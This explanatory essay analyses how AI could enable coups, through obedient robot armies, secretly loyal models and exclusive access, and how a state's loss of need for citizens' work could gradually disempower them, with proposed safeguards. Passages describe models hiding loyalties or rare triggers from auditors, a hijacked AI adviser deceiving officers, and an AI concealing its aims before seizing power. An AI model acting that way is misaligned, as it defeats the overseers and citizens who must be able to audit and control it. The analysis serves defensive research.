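Suppose a seizure of power needs the cooperation of 20 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If software takes over the work of 17 of them, the chance that the remaining three all comply is about 73%, six times as high, even though each is as likely to refuse as before. In Henan, two officials needed only three other people to turn more than a thousand health codes red.

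This calculation best fits the secret stage of a plot, when one person can end it by reporting it. Once troops are on the streets, a coup can survive some refusals. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but research on real coups strongly suggests that they don't.

### Following the expected winner

Singh's *Seizing Power* uses data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It explains the outcomes of these attempts as a coordination game. As with the two banks in a run, each officer's best choice depends on what the others are expected to do. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, and ending up on the losing side is dangerous, so they tend to join whichever side they expect to win, even if they dislike it. Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), reports that most of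 the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together and tell them that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for agreement.

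A small minority can win this way. *AI-enabled coups* mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. The stronger side can also lose because people expect it to. In Moscow in 1991, the rebel generals had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his supporters convinced the army and the public that troops were deserting the rebels. The generals began to doubt their own soldiers and cancelled their attack on parliament.

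Refusals are therefore linked. Suppose, for example, that all 20 people hear the same news before they decide. Half the time the news suggests that the coup will succeed, and each person has only a 1% chance of refusing. The other half of the time it suggests that the coup will fail, and each has a 19% chance of refusing, so the average is still 10%.

| Situation | All 20 comply | All 3 comply |
|---|---|---|
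| Each person decides independently | 12% | 73% |
| Everyone hears the same news, good or bad | 42% | 75% |
| The news suggests that the coup will fail | 1% | 53% |

Shared news more than triples the plotters' chances if they need 20 people, so the simple calculation overstates their average gain from replacing 17 of them. But the last row is closer to a stable democracy, where soldiers expect one another to refuse, and there the plotters' chances rise from about 1% to 53%. With these invented numbers, AI makes the greatest difference in the countries that have been safest from military coups.

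AI systems would act even less independently of one another than people do. If a model has a 10% chance of refusing a particular order and every copy reacts the same way, there is a 90% chance that all 20 copies in a group will comply. This uniformity could also protect a country, because a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them in every robot it controlled.

Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory, which takes seven of its eight case studies from Ghana, but thinks it leaves out ideology and civilians. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 assumed that soldiers would not follow them while he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals leaned towards supporting a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station and announced their victory, but President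 Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases are still consistent with the idea of coordination, since soldiers could also use their beliefs about Hitler or the emperor to predict whom their comrades would obey. But they suggest plotters find it much harder to control expectations when people have several sources of news.

Rulers also need people after they take power. Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to civilians because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A ruler with enough AI workers could keep the country running through a general strike.

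### Three ways to do without supporters

*AI-enabled coups* identifies three risk factors.

- AI workforces loyal to a leader: software and robots replace officials and soldiers, and follow one person's orders even when these conflict with the law. The leader may demand this quite openly.
- Secret loyalties: an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but has a hidden disposition to serve someone else. Researchers have built simple models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover.
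- Exclusive access: the AI systems that are best at planning, persuading, hacking or designing weapons stay in a few hands.

The first two matter only if armies and governments adopt such systems widely. Exclusive access could help a plotter before that happens, for example by providing better legal and political advice than a parliament or court can get. It could also make the first two more likely, because the person with the best AI can hide a system's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

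### Presidents, officers and developers

A head of state starts with the most authority. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a country that rushes to replace soldiers with robots because it fears a rival power. The president argues that the robots should obey their commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and the president, but don't specify which takes priority. Later, the president ignores a court ruling and people protest in the streets. Human soldiers might have refused to clear the protesters, but the robots do it, and judges and legislators learn that they can no longer stop the president.

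In the AXRP interview, Davidson points out that the president would not need brilliant advice from AI to see the advantage of having an obedient army. He thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but its text doesn't mention robots, and he isn't confident that it forbids a robot army that obeys the president alone.

The closest real case in the US government is much milder. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, two advisers used software to produce reasons that experienced staff might have refused to write. A court later ruled against them, and they had no armed force to resist the ruling, whereas a president with obedient robots could ignore the court as well.

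A president could also take a slower route that looks more like an executive takeover. With exclusive access to AI that excelled at campaigning and legal strategy, the governing party might win large majorities and remove checks one by one. Software could replace officials who still objected, including those in bodies that are supposed to check the president, such as an electoral commission.

Military officers lack a president's legal authority, so they have to win over other commanders. In one of the scenarios, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with access to powerful hacking tools take control of it and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. The message serves the same purpose as the radio announcement, but each officer hears it privately from a source they trust. This requires no robot soldiers, but it would work only if officers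 didn't check with anyone else. Turkey's rebels failed partly because people could hear from the president directly. Officers who can phone one another, or who use AI advisers from several suppliers, would be harder to fool.

Frontier developers have the best access to AI but no army. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He gives two reasons: soldiers have to operate the weapons, and armies buy from several companies, which would have to conspire. Both protections would weaken if one developer's models designed most weapons and those weapons no longer needed soldiers.

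A company's leaders would still have to hide what they were doing, whereas a president could act openly. A secret loyalty built into a model might have to survive years of testing by customers, auditors and the company's own employees, and somebody could later examine an old copy of the model with better methods. Davidson thinks a secret loyalty would be very hard to get away with today. Armed forces also use many kinds of equipment, which would probably run on hundreds of specialised AI systems. Loyalty in a general model would not automatically give anyone control of those systems, and military contractors would check their designs.

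Another scenario does not require the army's support. A company's AI makes years of technological progress in months, its robots build factories, and the factories produce drones before the government can react. This is the most speculative path because it requires an enormous technical lead and an industrial build-up that nobody stops in time.

Davidson thinks the danger of an executive coup is greatest in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, where the leader has removed many of the checks on their power. There, AI would be more likely to entrench an existing ruler than to install a new one.

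### AI far beyond present systems

*AI-enabled coups* assumes that AI outperforms top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that robots can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it plausible that such AI would arrive within five or ten years. They estimated that if an AI system used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030.

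Progress towards this has been uneven. AI is furthest along in hacking, as Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos suggests, and persuasion may not be far behind. In 2025 Davidson recalled being surprised by studies in which AI came close to matching the most persuasive humans. He expected strategic planning to take longer because the results of a political manoeuvre are messy and may take years to judge, whereas a model can check a mathematical answer or a piece of code at once.

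Replacing soldiers would take robots as well as software. A drone that chooses its own targets still depends on people who can refuse to load it, repair it or guard its base, unless machines do that work too. Better language models alone would therefore not replace everyone who could refuse orders in an army, although they could do so in an office that handles permits, payments or intelligence reports.

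### What military plans show

The second assumption is that militaries will deploy autonomous forces without adequate safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers some support for this, because the US military wants the freedom to use weapons that select people to kill without a human decision, and Congress has done little to restrict it.

The dispute isn't evidence of a plan to replace most soldiers, to use autonomous weapons against Americans, or to make those weapons carry out a president's illegal orders. An autonomous drone built to attack enemy vehicles abroad would be of limited use for controlling Washington.

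According to *AI-enabled coups*, current military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. This works as long as there are enough operators with time to think. The Israeli analysts who reportedly hurried through Lavender's targets could still reject them, but had little basis for doing so. An army can therefore lose much of the check its operators provide while people remain formally in charge.

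Armies also have strong reasons to be careful about the AI systems they buy, because they worry about foreign spies and hackers. Tests for sabotage by China could also reveal that a system is secretly loyal to its developer. Such tests would not stop a head of state who openly demanded obedience and had the authority to get it. A coup by a head of state is therefore more plausible than one by a developer, at least while human experts can still examine the systems.

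A plotter could seize power without automating the whole army. Davidson suggests that it could be enough if 10% of military AI systems obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule that AI weapons must stay out of domestic politics could therefore leave the plotter's systems unopposed. His example assumes that machines make up most of the army's strength. If human units still did, they could fight back unless they assumed that the coup had already succeeded.

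### How long a lead could last

Exclusive access is worth much less if others soon catch up. One measure of how quickly they might do so is the gap between closed models, which stay on their developers' or cloud companies' computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about four months in September.

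The gap between open and closed models is wider in some areas that matter for a coup. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matched the hacking and security skills of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because models have seen some of the public questions in training.

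No single closed developer was far ahead in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on a broad index of AI capabilities, with Google close behind. A company that tried to seize power at that time would have faced rivals with similar tools.

But these comparisons cover only released models, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before release, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that. The company's staff are then seven months ahead of someone who relies on open-weight models, although the published gap is three months. They may not be ahead of rival developers, which have unreleased models of their own.

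A lead of the same length could also matter more in future. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to speed up AI research. If research went ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would amount to nearly six years of progress at the current pace. Competitors whose research sped up equally could still keep up, so the danger would be greatest if one project accelerated well before the others.

Downloading a model also doesn't provide the data centres to run it. A journalist running one copy of a good model is at a disadvantage against a president running a million copies of the same model.

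The short gaps of late 2026 are therefore good evidence that no one company then had a lasting monopoly. They offer less protection against a government, which can restrict developers by law. The US government did so in June, though it did not give any official exclusive use of Anthropic's models. *AI-enabled coups* treats a single national AI project as especially risky because it would remove the competitors that now keep the gaps short.

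### Could the plotter control the AI?

A person who replaces human supporters with AI also loses the people who could stop the AI if something went wrong. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, sees some hope in this, because the risk may deter a coup. A model that can hide its loyalty from every outside tester might also be hiding other aims from its developer. The head of an AI company who is 95% sure that the model is loyal would still be taking a 1 in 20 chance of handing the country to a machine with its own aims, which is a large risk for someone who is already rich and influential.

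Davidson was not convinced, arguing that the developer would have trained the model to pass other people's tests and could still check it with tests the model had never seen. A company that already sold its model to armies and governments would have accepted much of the risk before it considered a coup. But he conceded that a plotter would want to spread the model faster than rivals spread theirs, which would increase the danger. Developers who take loss of control seriously therefore have a reason not to attempt a coup.

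The objection that plotters would fear losing control of the AI is weaker for a president who buys military AI from a supplier and believes the supplier's assurances. Someone reckless enough to attempt a coup may also not worry about losing control. AI that obviously pursued its own aims would deter most plotters. If it hid those aims well, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the coup might succeed for a while before the AI seized power for itself. Citizens would not regain power when the plotter lost it.

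## Gradual disempowerment: when a state no longer needs its citizens' work

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence to AI. Unlike a coup, it could happen without anyone planning it or wanting to seize power, even if every AI system did what its user asked.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so a government or company that neglects them too badly stops functioning. The paper suggests that this need for workers may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI did the work, the need would disappear, and votes and strikes would probably lose some of their force too.

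### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Cafés sell coffee because their customers have wages to spend, and the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it have wages to spend too.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate. AI that could do both would leave people fewer jobs to move into. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to adopt such AI even if they have doubts, because a company that waits for a person to approve each decision would lose business to faster rivals. The expectation alone could speed up this shift, because students and employers who think AI will soon do a job have less reason to spend years on training for it.

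Wages would then make up a shrinking share of income, and businesses would produce more for whoever had money to spend. In the milder outcome, people still get richer, through investments or state benefits, but have less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI companies outbid households for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

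Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has always depended on people to spread its ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going without many human followers. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. But people chose to spread Sydney, so the example doesn't show that culture can spread without them.

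Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their citizens. A state that needed skilled workers built schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace police and soldiers. Parliaments might still meet, but their members would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. Citizens might need an AI system of their own to understand the resulting laws.

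### Why losses in one area weaken the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections that could let a government correct a bad economy, or public opinion correct a bad government, can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both legislation and attitudes to smoking. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for campaigns against any limit on doing so, and grow richer still.

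A remedy in one area can also create a problem in another. Suppose AI puts most people out of work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can afford food again, but the government no longer depends on their taxes and can threaten to cut their payments. If the government regulates AI-generated news to protect public debate, it gains power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the government, but it would also make manipulating voters more valuable.

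It's less certain that a state income makes people powerless. Many retired people in rich democracies live largely on state pensions and can't strike, yet politicians hesitate to cut those pensions because so many pensioners vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose work the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who pay for those pensions and expect to receive their own later. No country has tested whether votes would protect a population in which hardly anyone worked.

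### AI revenue and oil revenue

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on money and compare AI with oil in rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource. The rulers of such a state can grow rich without productive citizens, so they have less reason to pay for schools or provide fair courts. Like oil, AI takes huge investments, and a few companies and governments are likely to control it. A state could tax those companies instead of its workers.

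People may still want human teachers, nurses or judges, but Drago and Laine argue that, for teachers, the problem is funding. The state would no longer profit from educating future workers, and parents without wages couldn't pay for schools themselves.

They expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the one that afflicts oil states. Oil runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. Advanced AI might remove both reasons to invest in people.

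But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both autocracies had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000 births. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, therefore wrongly lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

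Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that citizens could credibly threaten a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every threat early and use drones against an uprising. Their pessimism about autocracies therefore depends on AI surveillance and weapons as well as on tax revenue.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

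*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) found strong evidence that oil makes autocracies last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. The evidence on existing democracies is mixed. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no such benefit, and a few find that the effect depends on a country's wealth and institutions. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region.

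These comparisons could mislead, because oil-rich countries may be autocratic for other reasons, such as their colonial history. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2011).

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship changed around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Lall corrected for gaps in the data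 and also found that oil income had a negative effect on democracy after the nationalisations.

This timing supports the comparison with AI, because it suggests that oil harms democracy when the government receives the money. A country whose AI profits went to foreign companies might avoid that harm because its government wouldn't receive the revenue, though its workers could still lose their jobs.

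Researchers still disagree about the resource curse. In *The Institutions Curse*, Menaldo argues that weak institutions cause both dependence on resources and bad government. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of a curse in 100 developing countries, but only when they ignored the countries' existing institutions.

The most useful study on this question, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, they had gained about 9 percentage points relative to that average. Among countries whose production peaked after 1980, the gain was about 13 points. Government revenue fell, while protests for democracy became more common and elections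 more competitive.

Andersen and colleagues cautiously interpret this as cause and effect. But a government that loses oil money both depends more on taxpayers and has less to spend on soldiers and supporters, and the study can't fully separate these two effects. A government with large AI revenues would depend less on taxpayers and could spend more on keeping soldiers and supporters loyal.

### Norway and Guyana

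Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is still a strong democracy. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway had a stable democracy, capable officials and little corruption before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

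Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, has had much less time to adjust. ExxonMobil found large oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue. In 2020, the ruling party lost an election and refused to hand over power for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame ethnic division and a winner-take-all political system, both much older than the oil, rather than the resource curse. In 2014, the year before the discovery, a president from the other main party suspended parliament to avoid a no-confidence vote.

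If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it should do more to entrench existing autocracies than to bring down established democracies. This is reassuring for countries like the United States only if the comparison holds. Norway still taxes its workers, and oil didn't replace its teachers, police or soldiers. No rentier state has been able to do without human work, so the research on oil can't show what would happen to a democracy that could.

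### How much does a strike cost the state?

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusual leverage because it brought large numbers of workers together in workplaces that the economy depended on. Strikes were powerful because they were expensive. Workers could lose this leverage if the economy no longer needed their work.

Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on workers' wages and purchases. If a quarter of workers strike, the state loses 20 units. If those taxes supply only 20 units and AI companies pay the rest, the same strike costs the state 5 units, and a strike by every worker costs it 20.

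| Situation | Total revenue | Revenue from work | Cost of the strike | Share of revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most revenue comes from work | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| AI revenue replaces revenue from work | 100 | 20 | 5 | 5% |
| AI revenue comes on top of revenue from work | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5% |

In the last row, nobody has lost a job and workers pay as much tax as before, but the state has grown so rich from other sources that it can withstand a strike more easily. Rising employment and wages would therefore not prove that workers had kept their political leverage.

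The example treats all workers as equally important to the state's revenue, but a few thousand technicians at power stations and data centres might be able to stop much of the AI economy. Leverage might pass to them, at least until machines could do their work too.

It also leaves out most of politics:

- Votes. A government can lose an election however much AI companies pay in tax.
- Riots. A crowd that blocks a port or damages a data centre can impose costs far greater than the taxes its members pay.
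- Courts. Judges can order a government to pay benefits or release a prisoner, whatever the source of its revenue.
- Ownership. If citizens own shares in AI companies, they receive part of the profits, and the state has to tax them to get at that money.

Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, considers ownership the central issue. In *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (2025), he argues that AI can strengthen democracy only if governments redistribute the gains. Who controls the assets also matters. If people own shares directly, the government could use them as leverage only by confiscating them. A state fund like Norway's can pay for good public services, but politicians decide what happens to the money, so citizens still need a working democracy to protect their share.

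### Elections that continue but matter less

In Rose Hadshar's scenario, a country like the United States keeps the vote, but AI systems biased towards technology companies help parties choose candidates, who then compete over state handouts. When her interviewer, Qureshi, asked why people would give up political power that earlier generations had fought hard to win, Hadshar answered that they might happily go along with it because they would be getting richer.

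The small group that made the important decisions would also influence what the public wanted. For example, it could shape opinion on whether AI systems deserve rights. An election might then reflect voters' wishes accurately but do little to restrain the group that had shaped those wishes.

Hadshar is worried mainly because anyone can now offer their labour and nobody can confiscate their ability to work, but AI would make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who today has to find, persuade and organise workers could instead pay for more copies of an AI system. Wealth would then buy more power than it does now.

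One weakness of this scenario is that a party that lost elections because of a biased AI system would have strong reason to expose the bias and switch suppliers. The outcome Hadshar fears would require all the major parties to depend on companies with similar interests, or to fail to notice the bias. She also sees a more hopeful possibility, in which AI helps large numbers of people coordinate and makes the majority more powerful than before.

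### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people too much like onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that worsen the problem but hardly any that would slow it. They don't explain how people would interpret their loss of influence, organise against it or come into conflict with those who benefit.

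He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States and China's Communist Party has tighter control over its economy. Fear of advanced AI might even cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives, and this might change how people develop it.

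The criticism is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but they mostly explain why resistance would fail. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that AI surveillance would make protest harder. They don't say how large a protest movement would have to be, or why it would lose in every country.

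Jedlička leaves a similar gap by not specifying when resistance would succeed. He concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt. Most successful labour movements also won while employers and governments still needed workers. Their success shows that people fight back, but not that they could still win once employers and governments could safely ignore strikes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, resistance has the best chance early, when the losses are still small and easy to dismiss.

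*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI could make autocracies less secure, because they would have more unemployed and angry citizens and would rely on AI systems that don't respond to threats or appeals to loyalty. This is a useful objection to the idea that rulers would simply replace citizens with machines. But if the machines were reliably obedient, the anger of the unemployed would be less dangerous to the ruler.

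### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new AI model changes little until companies build useful products with it and people reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. Many jobs would shift towards instructing and supervising AI, and institutions would have time to adapt.

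Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, cost and sceptical managers could all slow the adoption of AI. They expect companies to hire fewer junior employees first and lay people off only later, but they think competition will eventually force reluctant companies to follow. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that supervision will keep people in charge, because AI systems may do too much work too quickly for anyone to check.

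Slow adoption of AI is a stronger argument against sudden mass unemployment than against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Whether the extra time helps depends on what governments do with it. They could spread ownership of AI companies or write new rules, but they could also get used to the revenue from AI.

The deeper disagreement is about whether people will remain better than AI at something employers will pay for. If they do, workers will keep some leverage even if adoption is fast, but otherwise they will eventually lose it even if adoption is slow. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a breakdown of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very harmful outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

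### Is the shift visible yet?

National figures don't yet show a state that can do without its citizens' work. The most obvious measure is labour's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable in the US for over a century, at around 60%. Other measures show a decline, including the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for businesses, which has fallen since about 2000. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so generative AI can't have caused it.

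Drago and Laine would see it as a sign of the intelligence curse if governments' revenue started to look more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 30% and 75% of revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Income taxes and social security contributions still bring in roughly half of OECD countries' tax revenue, and taxes on consumer spending also depend heavily on wages.

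The test is imperfect because companies with many employees also pay corporate tax, so a rising share of revenue from corporate tax need not come from AI. Norway would fail the test despite being well governed. A better sign of trouble would be a government that relied more on AI companies and also began to neglect schools, health care or civil rights.

Employment gives the clearest hint of change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to show a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. There was no such decline among more experienced workers in the same jobs. This matches Drago and Laine's prediction that junior employees would lose out first. But in October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption of the US labour market as a whole. Both studies predate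 the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

Even strong employment figures would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. Wages would be healthy in the early years under both this model and Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to measure influence more directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision.

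## Proposed safeguards, tested against the cases

Better measurements would show that people were losing influence, but somebody would still have to stop it. Legal scholars, AI researchers and AI companies have proposed safeguards ranging from votes in Congress to a tax on chatbots. Most of these safeguards would also move power from one group to another.

### Approval by Congress

The US Senate has to confirm the head of a government department, but no law requires a similar vote on software that could do most of the department's work. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) sets out a five-step proposal for Congress to vote on such systems too.

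1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. A law bans AI in these areas by default. It exempts testing, and narrow systems that are unlikely to replace many officials.
3. To use a banned system, the president sends Congress a description of it, its test results and safeguards, and the people and purposes it is for.
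4. Congress negotiates changes and passes a law that permits this one deployment, perhaps with an expiry date.
5. Officials who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, as do companies that wilfully help them.

O'Keefe's ban would change who benefits from deadlock. A president can now deploy a system and veto any bill to stop it, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Under the ban, 218 representatives could keep the system switched off, and so could 41 senators by refusing to end debate.

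The rule would have covered about half of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. AI analysis of Americans' data would probably count as domestic intelligence, but autonomous weapons used abroad are not on O'Keefe's list. Grants are not on the list either, so two officials could still have used ChatGPT to help cancel 1,400 of them. The rule would not have applied to the transfer of Medicaid records, which required no AI.

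A president could try to evade the rule by calling a working system a test, or by splitting it into several narrow tools. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent abuse of the testing exemption. The penalties may be weak while the president is in office, because federal prosecutors work for the president, but a supplier would also have to worry about prosecution under the next president.

O'Keefe accepts that Congress is unpopular, polarised and short of technical knowledge. He proposes a new research office with separate staff for each party, and notes that early Congresses set even troop numbers and daily rations. But expertise would not help if the majority belonged to the president's party and approved whatever the president sent.

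### Software that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe has also argued that government AI should be "law-following", meaning that it refuses orders to break the law, as a conscientious official would. This could restore some of the protection lost when automation replaces people who might refuse. It would be most valuable in a robot army, because an order to fire on peaceful protesters is plainly illegal.

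The humanities grants are a harder case. The DOGE official's question to ChatGPT was legal, and nothing in it revealed that he had no authority to cancel the grants. An official can evade a law-following system by giving it harmless-looking pieces of an illegal plan. People can be misled in the same way. The guards who turned away depositors in Henan thought they were enforcing a health rule.

Software may also have to act before anyone knows what the law requires, which gives power to whoever writes its rule for unclear cases. Canada's order to freeze protesters' accounts appeared to have the force of law, but its legality is still before the courts. Law-following software at a bank would have frozen the accounts if its designers had built it to follow the government's lawyers. If they had built it to rely on its own reading of the law, a software company's training choices could have overruled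 an elected government.

Another limit O'Keefe points out is that the law has gaps, and clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Profiling citizens from lawfully held records may be one such gap. This is one reason he wants Congress to examine each system's "character", much as senators examine a nominee's past conduct.

A narrower version might be more practical. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to comply automatically with court orders or to report abuses to Congress. Software that blocked access to Medicaid data as soon as a judge forbade use of the data would have helped in the ICE case, but it could not have recalled the file ICE had already shared in a Teams chat.

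### Several suppliers

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If the reports of a shutdown near Kherson are correct, a second satellite network could have kept Ukrainian units there connected. Switching costs would make a spare supplier much more expensive in England's hospitals.

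Buying military AI from several suppliers gives mixed protection against secret loyalties. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its model. The chance that all three have done so is only 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one has is 14%, up from 5% with a single supplier. The country is safer only if the loyal systems, or human soldiers, would resist the disloyal ones. Otherwise, more suppliers would increase the likelihood of Davidson's scenario, in which a small disloyal share of military AI is enough to seize power because the rest does nothing.

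Using several suppliers moves power from companies to governments. Hegseth could do without Anthropic, and the Israeli unit without Microsoft, because both had other vendors. A government can also demand the same terms from all its suppliers, as Hegseth did with his "any lawful use" clause. If they all agree to obey the president, having more of them does not restrain the president any further.

### Loyalty audits and shared access

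*AI-enabled coups* recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties by examining the model itself, its training data and its training code. Test prompts alone can easily miss a rare trigger, but auditors might find the training examples that taught the model to respond to it. Such an audit could have addressed the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude before delivery.

A company's leaders could still remove the evidence before the auditors arrived, especially if AI had replaced the employees who might report them. *AI-enabled coups* therefore calls for security that works even against senior executives. Audits would not help against a president who openly demanded obedience.

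Auditors and whoever chose them would also gain power. A president who controlled the auditors could have them delay a critic's model and approve an ally's. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to rely on the executive's own AI testing centre, and his proposed research office would answer to Congress alone.

*AI-enabled coups* also recommends that developers share their best models with several independent groups, so that no small circle has exclusive access. Anthropic's gradual expansion of access to Mythos is a partial example. Sharing it more widely in April would have helped the European banks and officials who had to wait, but also given attackers more chances to obtain a powerful hacking tool. In June, a single government order ended access for everyone.

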